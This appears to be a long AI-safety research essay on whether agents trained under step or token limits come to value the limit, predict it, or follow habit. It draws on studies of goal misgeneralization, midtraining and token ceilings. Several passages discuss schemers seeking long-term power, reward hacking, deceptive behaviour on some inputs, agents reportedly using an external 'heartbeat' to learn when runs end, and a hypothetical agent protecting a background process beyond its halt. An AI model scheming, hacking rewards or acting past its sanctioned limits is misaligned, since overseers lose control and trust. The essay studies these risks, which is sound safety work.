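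A preference for speed does little to distinguish the goal-limited agent from the forecast-limited one. Both compare building the tool with plain work, and each has to check its goal or its forecast to know how far ahead to look. A habitual agent skips the comparison, so a preference for speed favours it over both.

A token limit can make the reward depend on speed. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens and the shortest correct answer takes 950. If it first spends 100 tokens considering when it will be halted and what is worth doing before then, the halt cuts off its answer and it scores 0. A model that starts answering immediately scores 1. Neither valuing the limit nor predicting it helps if thinking about it leaves too few tokens for the answer.

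Hubinger suggests that written reasoning may favour the shortest reasoning for each input, rather than the smallest maximum length across all inputs. A model could then use a routine for easy tasks and plan only for hard ones. In his setting, this would make the model deceptive on only some inputs. Under a token limit, the model could rely on habit for short tasks and on a prediction of the limit for long ones.

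Belrose and Pope give another reason to expect routines. They doubt that training will produce a separate part for the goal that could change without changing the rest of the network. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that such flexibility is inefficient, because the network has to keep information useful only for other goals and can't use shortcuts that suit its present task. An agent that has only processed files in ten-step runs has little use for that flexibility. If its network specializes completely, it has no goal to attach a limit to, and the toy count doesn't apply.

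Hubinger doubts that a strong preference for speed would last, because he expects it to make models worse. He points to translation models of different sizes, where the smallest models that fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. He uses size as a stand-in for computation. But Carlsmith's measure of simplicity also counts parameters, so the same result could also count against that kind of simplicity, and it doesn't clearly favour either speed or simplicity.

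Routines also become harder to store as tasks become more varied. With one tool, a routine needs only a single threshold, such as building the tool if more than 12 steps remain. With 20 tools that take different times to build and can speed each other up, it needs rules for many combinations, whereas a planner can use the same calculation for all of them. Varied training therefore makes planning simpler than storing routines, which may outweigh the fact that planning is slower. But the calculation works equally well whether the limit is in the goal or in the forecast.

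## Whether the agent's forecast of being stopped makes a limited goal unnecessary

One argument for expecting forecast-limited agents does not depend on which goal is simpler. To plan well under an enforced limit, an agent has to predict the halt, or it will start making tools it never gets to use. Once it predicts the halt, every plan it considers ends there, and it scores as well as the limit allows. Adding the limit to its goal would change none of its actions in training, so reward does not favor adding it, and an agent that started with an unlimited goal can keep that goal.

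The same forecast can also support the opposite conclusion, because it makes a limited goal easier to form even though it makes one less necessary. An agent that predicts the halt already represents the limit somewhere in its network, and a goal that refers to that representation is much simpler than one that spells out a deadline. Training would still have to add the reference while the agent was losing points, because if the forecast is already perfect, all episodes score 10 and the updates stop.

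An agent with an unlimited goal can keep losing points for a long time, because it does plain work only when it is very confident that the run will stop at 10 steps. If it sees more than about a 2.2% chance that the run will last 100 steps instead, it expects more files from building the tool than from plain work, so it builds. If the run might last 1,000 steps, a 0.2% chance is enough. The goal-limited agent does plain work whatever it believes about the halt. When the agent with the unlimited goal builds the tool and loses two points, the update may reduce its doubt about the halt, but it may instead reduce the value it gives to later files. The argument for forecast-limited agents assumes that the update reduces the doubt first.

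### Does competence require a world model?

Several theorems support the first premise, that an agent can't do well without predicting what will happen. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment of causally connected variables. They measure its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. They prove that if regret stays small when someone changes any of the variables, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms.

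Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable, but an enforced limit never changes in training. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, but an agent that builds tools does affect it. They expect that this second assumption could be dropped.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version for agents that act over many steps. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular result, with an error of at most:

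$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer asks the agent to choose between two incompatible aims: getting the result at most k times in a series of attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how probable the result is. For a perfect agent and a probability of 0.5, the error in this estimate is at most 0.1 with 51 attempts and 0.01 with 5,001. Rare events are harder to estimate. With 51 attempts and a probability of 0.01, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability, so a competent agent might never learn about a small hazard.

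The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. A permanent halt breaks the last assumption because the agent can't reach any other state afterward. We could restore the assumption by treating the reset as part of the environment, so that step 10 leads back to step 1. But the proof also requires goals that involve many attempts at the same transition, and a ten-step episode contains only one halt. If training scores the agent one episode at a time, the agent never faces such a goal.

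Later work relaxes other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, but still assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between two things if its goals never test the difference.

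If training does test the limit, Nayebi's results imply that the agent must keep track of it to do well. Suppose two histories look the same at the current step, but the best choices in them are opposite. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must do badly in at least one. So if runs last either 10 or 20 steps and the designers announce the length only at the start, the agent has to remember the announcement. But it could use that memory either to predict the halt or to decide which files to value.

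Some competent agents need no model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals about the next step, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The agent that cares only about spending the current step on a file similarly needs no model, and it scores 10 in the ten-step task.

Even an optimal policy for a single goal contains information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates this as n log m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions, and the result also holds for rewards over a finite time. With two actions, that is one bit per state, enough to record which action is better there. A habitual agent's routine can hold this information without any separate prediction of the halt. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows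 only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, as a forecast-limited agent must.

A forecast can also be correct throughout training for the wrong reason. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments turn out in its training environment. Two causal models fit everything it has seen. If a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, one model predicts success rates of 20% and 80% for the two treatments, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. In the same way, one file agent might expect a halt because the step counter has reached 10, and another because its instructions give a budget of 10. Both are right in every training episode, but only the second would expect a longer run if the instructions gave a budget of 20.

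### When the limit seldom changes the best action

An agent may also do well when neither its goal nor its forecast includes a limit. If there is no tool to build, processing files is the best plan for a run of any length. A model with five minutes for a maths problem usually does best by starting work on it, whether or not it expects to be cut off.

Suppose the tool is available in one task out of 100. An agent that never expects a halt builds the tool in that task and scores 8, but scores 10 in the other 99, so its average is 9.98. DeepSeek-AI's method compares answers to the same task, so each update against building is as strong as before, but these updates are rare. Until training has corrected the agent, it has neither a limited goal nor a forecast of being stopped, the two things this argument is meant to compare.

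On many real tasks, working longer may not improve the result. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and asked them to work for set lengths of time. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same at both lengths on nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose on only about a quarter. If training tasks are similar, a limit will often make no difference to the best plan.

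Even when the limit does matter, the forecast need not be exact. The six-step tool is worth building only if more than 12 steps remain, so an agent that expects 12 steps behaves like one that expects 10. A second tool that also doubles the agent's speed but takes only four steps to build is worth building if more than eight steps remain. An agent that expected only seven would pass it up and score 10 instead of 12. To choose correctly about both tools, the agent must expect between 8 and 12 steps. Nayebi proves a general result along these lines. Bets on whether an event will happen can leave its probability undetermined, even if the agent always bets correctly, but comparing the event with lotteries at many different odds reveals the probability. A greater variety of tasks therefore requires a more precise record of the limit, wherever the agent keeps it.

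### Agents that learn only values

A value function can account for the limit without a separate forecast. Suppose the file agent's network takes the number of steps left as input and outputs one value for plain work and another for building the tool. With ten steps left, the values are 10 and 8, and with seven left they are 7 and 2. If the learning algorithm counts nothing after the halt, neither value includes files that would be processed after it.

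A later file could contribute nothing because the agent doesn't want it or because the agent doesn't expect to process it. The network doesn't record which reason applies, so it has no separate belief and preference. The argument from the forecast doesn't apply to this agent, and neither does its reverse, because the agent has no separate forecast that a goal could refer to.

How such an agent uses extra time depends on how its network handles unfamiliar inputs. In training, each extra step left adds 1 to the value of plain work and 2 to the value of building the tool. If the network continues both trends, its outputs with 20 steps left are 20 and 28, and the agent builds the tool, as a forecast-limited agent would. But if the network is given the current step number instead of the number left, announcing a 20-step run doesn't change its input at step 1. It still outputs 10 and 8, and the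 agent does plain work. The agent's response to an extension can therefore depend on which number the designers display.

Adding a world model wouldn't necessarily improve this agent's choices. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a world model's prediction adds no evidence, because the model computes it from information the agent already had. The best rule that chooses directly from that information is at least as good as any rule that also uses the prediction. However, the theorem compares rules that use the same information, not networks of the same size, so a forecast could still let a smaller network choose equally well.

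A separate forecast of the halt would save the most repetition in an agent with many tasks. The values for sorting files, answering questions and repairing software must all exclude anything after the same halt, so a network could represent that halt once and use it for every task. Richens and colleagues also find that an observer needs to see an agent's policies for several goals before it can fully work out the environment. A language model trained on thousands of kinds of task is therefore more likely to have a separate forecast than a robot trained only to hop. But a shared record of the time left could also influence what the model values.

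### How well language models predict their limits

The closest test to an enforced halt is in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026). Two copies of a language model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job contract. If time ran out, there was no deal. Each message used up time at a rate of 150 words per minute, and both agents' instructions included this rule.

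The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, an older OpenAI model. When the agents learned only the total time at the start, they closed 12 of 300 deals, or 4%. When every message also gave the seconds left, they closed 97 of 300, or 32%. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but the agents with the countdown were much more willing to accept them. The same model could clearly negotiate to a deadline counted in turns, since it closed at least 98% of deals under a limit of five to nine turns.

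Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that the countdown may have helped partly by drawing attention to the deadline. In follow-up tests, verbal cues of urgency sometimes worked better than a number, but repeating the original total did not reliably help. So an agent can have the information it needs to predict a halt and still fail to act on it.

Some newer models keep to a requested time much better than earlier ones. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, compared with 39% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The agents could check a clock, but nothing halted a run when the requested time was up, so these figures measure how well agents pace themselves, not whether they expect to be stopped.

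Keeping to a requested time is a different skill from predicting how long a task will take. Astra typically missed a requested time by a factor of only 1.18, but its forecasts of its own running time on tasks without a time request were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Sol's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8 and Fable's by 2.6, and most forecasts were too high. The agents estimated the length of a finished run well when the record contained timestamps and similar clues. Without these clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6. The models seem to infer the time from clues around them more than they track it themselves.

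Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, studied budgets of tokens, money and other resources. They recorded an agent completing a task without a budget constraint, then showed the same model each partial run and asked it to estimate a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. They tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, multi-step searches, software repairs and warehouse management.

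In all 20 model-task combinations, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most warnings came in the last fifth. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at these predictions (correlation about 0.35). Training raised a small model's accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

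The errors in *BAGEN* concern what the agent itself needs, not when the halt will come. Suppose the file agent knows it has ten steps but thinks the tool takes three steps to build instead of six. It builds the tool because it expects to get 14 files that way, but it gets only 8. A goal-limited agent with the same mistaken belief would do the same. Such errors therefore lower both agents' reward, whereas doubt about the halt lowers only the reward of the agent with the unlimited goal. The negotiation results are stronger evidence against the argument, because those agents knew the deadline and still didn't adjust their plans to it.

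Training can help a model keep to a time limit. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, first on examples that kept to time limits and then with reinforcement learning that gave no reward for late answers. They tested it on competition mathematics problems with three quarters of the usual time. It finished on time in 53% of cases, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training. The only tool provided was a timer, which the trained model used on every problem and Qwen3-8B used on about half. This supports the premise that an agent can learn from reward to track a limit, at least when the limit often makes a difference.

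Agents may also look for the limit themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation which reported that agents thought to come from internal OpenAI runs used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. An agent that does this is trying to predict when it will be stopped, but that information could be useful to it whether or not its goal had a limit.

For current models, the argument is most plausible when their input shows the remaining turns or tokens, and least plausible when the limit is in seconds and they have to track it themselves. None of these studies tested models on the limits used in their original training, which they may know better. A poor forecast also doesn't imply a limited goal, because the model could be relying on routine or losing reward.

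### Model time and calendar time

If a model learns its budget in steps or tokens, as Carlsmith suggests it may, its count can diverge from calendar time whenever training pauses, a simulation runs at a different speed or a user is slow to reply. Waiting for tools widens the gap. Ma and colleagues treat an agent's total time as the time spent generating text plus the time spent waiting for tools, so an agent that generates little text can still take hours if its tools are slow.

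Suppose each of the agent's ten steps takes a minute in training. The agent can spend the first step starting a background process that finishes one file an hour and shuts down when the agent is halted. The process would finish nothing in the remaining nine minutes, so neither a goal-limited nor a forecast-limited agent starts it. After training, each step waits for a person's approval and takes a day. The process now finishes 24 files per step, or 216 by the end of step 10, so both agents start it. The goal-limited agent still cares only about its ten steps, but they now last ten days, and it has a reason to protect the process throughout.

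If the limit is only in the agent's forecast, evidence can correct the unit in which the agent measures it. Suppose the designers halt the deployed agent after eight hours, however many steps it has taken. A forecast-limited agent that expects ten day-long steps will plan for ten days, but it will shorten its plans if it learns about the eight-hour rule. A goal-limited agent that learns the rule will also shorten its plans, because it can do nothing after the halt. But it will still value everything up to step 10, including files that a process finishes days after the halt. To make it care only about the first eight hours, the designers would have to change its goal.

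## What is learned first and what is never exercised

When two solutions earn the same reward, training may settle on whichever it reaches first. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin was the only way to earn points, but during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

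Langosco and colleagues expect such substitute goals to be easier to learn than the intended one. The network may learn the relevant feature more easily, or the substitute may give more frequent feedback. When moving right always reaches the coin, the agent gains nothing by learning about coins.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare levels like these sometimes fail to help. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best policy for the substitute goal is also a best policy for the true one. If distinguishing levels make up 2% of training, and training stops improving a policy once its average score is within 3% of the best possible, then training can leave unchanged a policy that pursues the substitute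 goal everywhere. They propose using an adversary that looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short and trains it on those.

This kind of adversary needs at least one distinguishing level to find. A ten-step run with a clean reset never distinguishes the goal "every file" from the goal "every file by step 10". Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions may be necessary when no distinguishing level is available before deployment.

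The toy network with two weights, g for the value of later files and f for the expectation of reaching them, shows how an agent's starting point could then decide the outcome. Each weight falls in proportion to the other, so g² − f² stays constant if the updates are small. An agent that starts with g = 1 and f = 0.5 stops building when f reaches 0. By then g has fallen only to √0.75, or about 0.87, so the agent is forecast-limited. If it starts with g = 0.5 and f = 1 instead, it ends with g = 0 and f at about 0.87, which makes it goal-limited.

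The speed of learning matters in the same way. If both weights start at 1 but the forecast learns four times as fast as the goal, f reaches 0 while g is still 0.87.

### Goals learned in sequence

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects its later choices. Their agents saw a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and moved one square at a time. Reaching the goal object earned 1 point, and every other move subtracted 0.1. The goal was one of 12 objects, each black, red or blue and in one of four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each for 3 million steps, then trained copies of them on a further goal for another 3 million. This produced 108 agents for the main analysis.

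They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each pair. The objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes, made 276 pairs. Training had given these agents no reason to choose one object over another, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

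Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found that a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns to pursue therefore depends on the particular features and network, and there is no general rule to apply to deadlines.

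Early goals also had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds, although the later training had rewarded neither. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Following red already led it to the goal, so it had little reason to learn about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking.

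Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with ten numbers, and fitted settings control how readily the agent learns each colour and shape and how far it confuses them. If every feature is equally easy to learn and none are confused, the model reduces to a simple rule:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{T - v_{\text{old}}}{2}\,\phi$$

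Here w lists the values of the features, and φ has a 1 for each of the goal's two features and a 0 elsewhere. The goal's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises it to a target T. Whatever is missing gets split equally between the two features. With T = 1 and all values starting at zero, the rule gives:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
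| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Order matters only when the two goals share a feature. Brown and Young likewise saw strong order effects in their agents only in that case.

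The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties. Accuracy was 87.10% for a version without the order of training and 77.28% for a version with only the last goal. An agent's whole training history therefore matters a good deal, but its order accounts for only a small part of the variation. The evidence comes from one kind of network on one kind of task, with a single training run for each agent.

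### From objects to limits

Every maze episode had a cut-off at 200 steps, and Brown and Young never varied it or let an agent run past it. The agents also had no clock. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of them valued or predicted the limit, and its results apply to deadlines only by analogy.

Suppose developers train the file-processing agent first on 100-step runs and then on ten-step runs, announcing the length each time. In the long runs, it learns to build the tool to help with files much later in the run. If early goals persist as they did in the mazes, the agent should keep some of that interest in later files after training on the short runs.

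However, the later training in the mazes didn't penalize an agent's earlier liking for blue diamonds, because there were none to chase. In ten-step runs, an agent loses two points whenever its interest in later files leads it to build the tool. The interest avoids this penalty only if the agent already understands the announcement. If the long training included runs of many announced lengths, the agent may do plain work as soon as it reads "10", and the short runs then change nothing. If it had only seen "100", it may build the tool at first, and the updates could reduce either its interest in later files or its expectation of reaching them.

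Brown and Young's model can't represent the difference between valuing a limit and predicting it. It gives each object a value but has no separate forecast, so a change in what the agent expects would look like a change in what it wants.

### A means that becomes an end

The behavioral selection model, proposed in December 2025, is a more general way to think about equal reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, summarises and extends it. The model asks how far the behaviour that a motivation produces in training helps that motivation to keep its influence over the AI. Three families of motivation do about equally well:

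- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected by training.
- Schemers want something that being selected will let them get later, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Because selection doesn't separate these families, the outcome depends on what the essay calls "implicit priors", such as preferences for simple or fast solutions and the effect of disuse. Selection doesn't separate the goal-limited and forecast-limited agents either. An agent with an unlimited goal has a reason to scheme only if it expects to have some influence after training, so it has no reason to if it believes that the halt ends its influence for good.

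One argument from disuse is that an agent that always pursues something as a means may come to value it as an end. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist would change only by getting better at stacking bricks, and thinks it plausible that they would come to love the work. A forecast-limited agent finishes files by step 10 because that is the most it expects to achieve. After enough training, it might similarly come to want this for its own sake, which would make it goal-limited.

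Langosco and colleagues observed an agent treating a means as an end. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed the reward. The experiment doesn't show that the agent first wanted chests and later came to want keys instead, because it may have valued keys from the start.

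### Machinery that training never uses

The other argument from disuse is that an agent could lose reasoning it never uses. According to Redwood Research, a schemer needs extra reasoning to stop seeking a high score when a high score no longer serves its long-term goal. If training never uses that reasoning, it may fade, if it formed at all. Similarly, a forecast-limited agent has no use for plans about what to do at step 11, so it might lose them and be left caring only about the first ten steps.

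An interest in later files might not disappear along with the plans. If the network values a file at step 3 and at step 12 with the same calculation, every episode exercises that calculation, and only the plans and skills for continuing go unused. An agent that lost those would still value additional files, even if it handled the extra steps badly.

Disuse could also have the opposite effect. An agent might have the limit in both its goal and its forecast. Either one is enough to keep it from building the tool, so it scores the same with one as with both. If one decays, the agent becomes goal-limited or forecast-limited, depending on which remains. It would start to build the tool and lose points only if both weakened. Redwood Research notes a similar weakness in its own argument. Some fitness-seekers would pursue influence by means other than scoring well, and that readiness could decay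 in training just as a schemer's extra reasoning could.

The argument also needs a mechanism that removes unused machinery, because a gradient of zero leaves a weight unchanged. Weight decay could do this. Over 10,000 updates, a weight shrinks by about 63% if each update removes one ten-thousandth of it, but by only 0.1% if each removes one ten-millionth. A short training run with small updates could therefore leave unused machinery almost intact.

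Weights can drift as well as shrink. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that once a model behaves well in training for the sake of some later goal, the content of that goal stops affecting its score. Training could then turn a model that wants paperclips into one that wants staples. It could likewise raise or lower the value that a forecast-limited agent puts on an eleventh file.

Longer episodes give a model more practice at planning ahead. Carlsmith suggests that models trained on month-long tasks would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences, and so more likely to care about what happens after the episode. He also has a vague intuition that such a model is more likely than one trained on five-minute tasks to care about the indefinite future, but he says he can't justify it.

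One of Redwood Research's two cautions about this way of predicting motivations is path dependence. We should expect high-scoring motivations mainly when selection is strong and nothing in the training history keeps the agent from exploring them. For example, if early penalties stop the file-processing agent from ever building the tool, it can't learn from later 20-step runs that building the tool would now raise its score, because no sampled episode includes one.

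An AI's motivations may also change after training as it reflects on them, and shared memory could spread the changes to other copies. According to the essay, long-term goals are somewhat likely to win out, because an AI that wants reward now has less reason to make sure it still wants that later. This isn't certain, since shaping future motivations can serve short-term aims too. An agent that left training mostly goal-limited, with a slight interest in later files, might not stay that way.

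### What human text contributes

Before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about deadlines, such as exams that end when time is called and parking meters that run out. The model may therefore predict a halt as soon as its instructions mention a budget. In the toy network, this corresponds to a low starting value of f. An agent that starts with g = 1 and f = 0.2 stops building when g is still 0.98, so the training hardly changes its goal.

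Human text also describes attitudes to limits. Exam candidates would usually welcome ten more minutes, and authors ask publishers for extensions. Like a forecast-limited agent, they still want what they were working towards after the deadline has passed. Other people in these texts go home at the end of a shift and stop thinking about the work. Nobody seems to have tested which attitude a model is more likely to adopt when it trains under a limit.

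The closest experiments use midtraining, which is extra training on documents between pretraining and the later stages. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives each job to the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year. Others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then learned from the same 8,192 examples, and in each one the crew required by the charter was also the most profitable choice.

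When the team later made the two motivations conflict, models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and models that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples fitted both motivations equally well, so the earlier reading determined which one the models adopted. To test a limit the same way, one group of models could read about agents that care only about work done within their budget, and another about agents that would gladly continue past it, before both groups train on identical ten-step runs.

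But the effect weakened sharply when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motivation. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The models trained on the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Ten-step runs contain no examples of what to do at step 11, but they could contain opportunities to affect what happens after the halt, such as the scheduled job. If agents trained with reward are equally sensitive, a few such opportunities could outweigh a lot of reading.

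The charter documents also had less effect when reward replaced the examples. In a smaller model, they increased charter-following by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

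Other groups have found different results on how long the effects of midtraining last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of reading about misaligned AIs tended to disappear once a model had been trained to reason. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found more lasting benefits in *Teaching Claude Why*. According to Baines and colleagues, documents about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow improved behaviour in new situations, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. These studies used different documents, models and later training, so they don't show how long a lesson about deadlines would last.

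### The same behaviour with a different explanation

An explanation can also come during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model picked up both habits. When the team trained it on the same answers but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, then removed the instruction for the test, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

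Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. The meaning of the instruction matters. Training a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In another test, they found that an instruction mentioning the flaws reduced this effect, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them did not.

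This method also works for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to do this became more misaligned in general. When prompts presented the hacking as acceptable, the models scored about as well on alignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. Training on documents also made models believe the hacking was acceptable, and they defended this belief even in debate, but it didn't prevent the wider misalignment.

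Documents have worked better when a prompt referred back to them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker and trained a model on documents in which AIs behave badly only when the marker is present. They then trained the model to give harmful advice, with the marker in every prompt, and tested it without the marker. It misbehaved in 17% of tests on other topics, against 41% for a model not trained on the documents. The marker did nothing for models that had never learned its meaning. But the method failed with a smaller and a larger model, prompts resembling those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

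If limits work the same way, announcing one could help preserve an unlimited goal. An instruction such as "You will be halted after ten steps" gives the agent a reason to make short plans, so training is less likely to change what the agent values. If the announcement later gives a higher number, the agent could return to longer plans.

Even an instruction to care only about the first ten steps might not produce a goal-limited agent. The instruction too would explain the short plans, so the agent might adopt the goal only while the instruction was present, just as the model trained with the instruction about Spanish went back to English without it. But Tan and colleagues' experiments used examples to imitate, whereas a ten-step run gives an agent only a score. If the instruction makes the agent do plain work from the start, every episode scores 10, so reward changes neither the agent's goal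 nor its forecast.

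## What models trained under token limits do when the limit is raised

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer. Developers often train them with a fixed limit on output length. When an output reaches the limit, the training code cuts it off, and the checking program usually finds no final answer and scores it as wrong. Several teams have tested such models under a much higher limit, which is the closest existing equivalent to raising the limit on the file-processing agent.

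### How a token ceiling differs from a ten-step run

A token ceiling is an enforced limit, but the model may never be told what the ceiling is. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the prompt only asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The model isn't told about the cut-off afterwards either, so any prediction of it would have to form through the training updates alone.

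A token ceiling also rewards brevity, which the ten-step run didn't. The file agent keeps the credit for every file it finishes by step 10, but a maths answer cut off one token before its result gets no reward. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, 8 with 6,000 tokens and 8 with 10,000, all of which would be correct if they could finish. Under a ceiling of 8,000, the long answers score 0 and get an advantage of −1. The update makes all the text in them less probable, including a double-check at token 500. The model can therefore become terser from its first line without learning anything about the limit at token 8,000.

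In the tests described here, the prompts didn't announce that the ceiling had risen, so a forecast-limited agent would still expect the old one.

### Short answers under a high ceiling

Liu and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under different token limits, with no other reward for being brief. The 8,192-token limit cut off more than 45% of answers at first and still more than 10% after 200 training steps. They then let every copy write up to 32,768 tokens on four sets of maths problems, the hardest of which came from AIME, an American competition for school students.

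| Training ceiling | Average length, all sets | Average length, AIME | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 15,956 | 28.9% |
| 10,240 | 3,489 | 5,458 | 26.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 4,465 | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 2,821 | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 2,481 | 19.2% |
| 2,048 | 943 | 1,029 | 15.8% |

The copies kept writing short answers after the limit was raised to 32,768 tokens. On average they used between a third and a half of their old ceiling, and on AIME the copies with lower ceilings solved fewer problems. A forecast-limited agent that knew about the new limit, and still had the skill to use the extra tokens, should have written more on AIME, so the results are evidence against that kind of agent. But a goal-limited agent would have behaved this way, and so would a forecast-limited agent that still expected the old ceiling. Most answers probably ended well before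 the model could have discovered the change.

A habitual agent, one that keeps its work short from a trained routine, would do the same. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" became rarer per token as answers got shorter. The update in the 16-answer example would produce this pattern, but a model that planned around a ceiling might also recheck its work less.

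In the same paper, halting a model at 4,096 tokens shortened its answers much more than offering it a bonus for staying within that length. The model offered the bonus had a far higher ceiling. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, plus half a point if the answer met the 4,096-token target. Long answers could still earn reward, and the model kept writing them for hard problems, averaging 5,915 tokens on AIME and solving 31.0% of the problems. The copy halted at 4,096 tokens averaged 2,481 and solved 19.2%.

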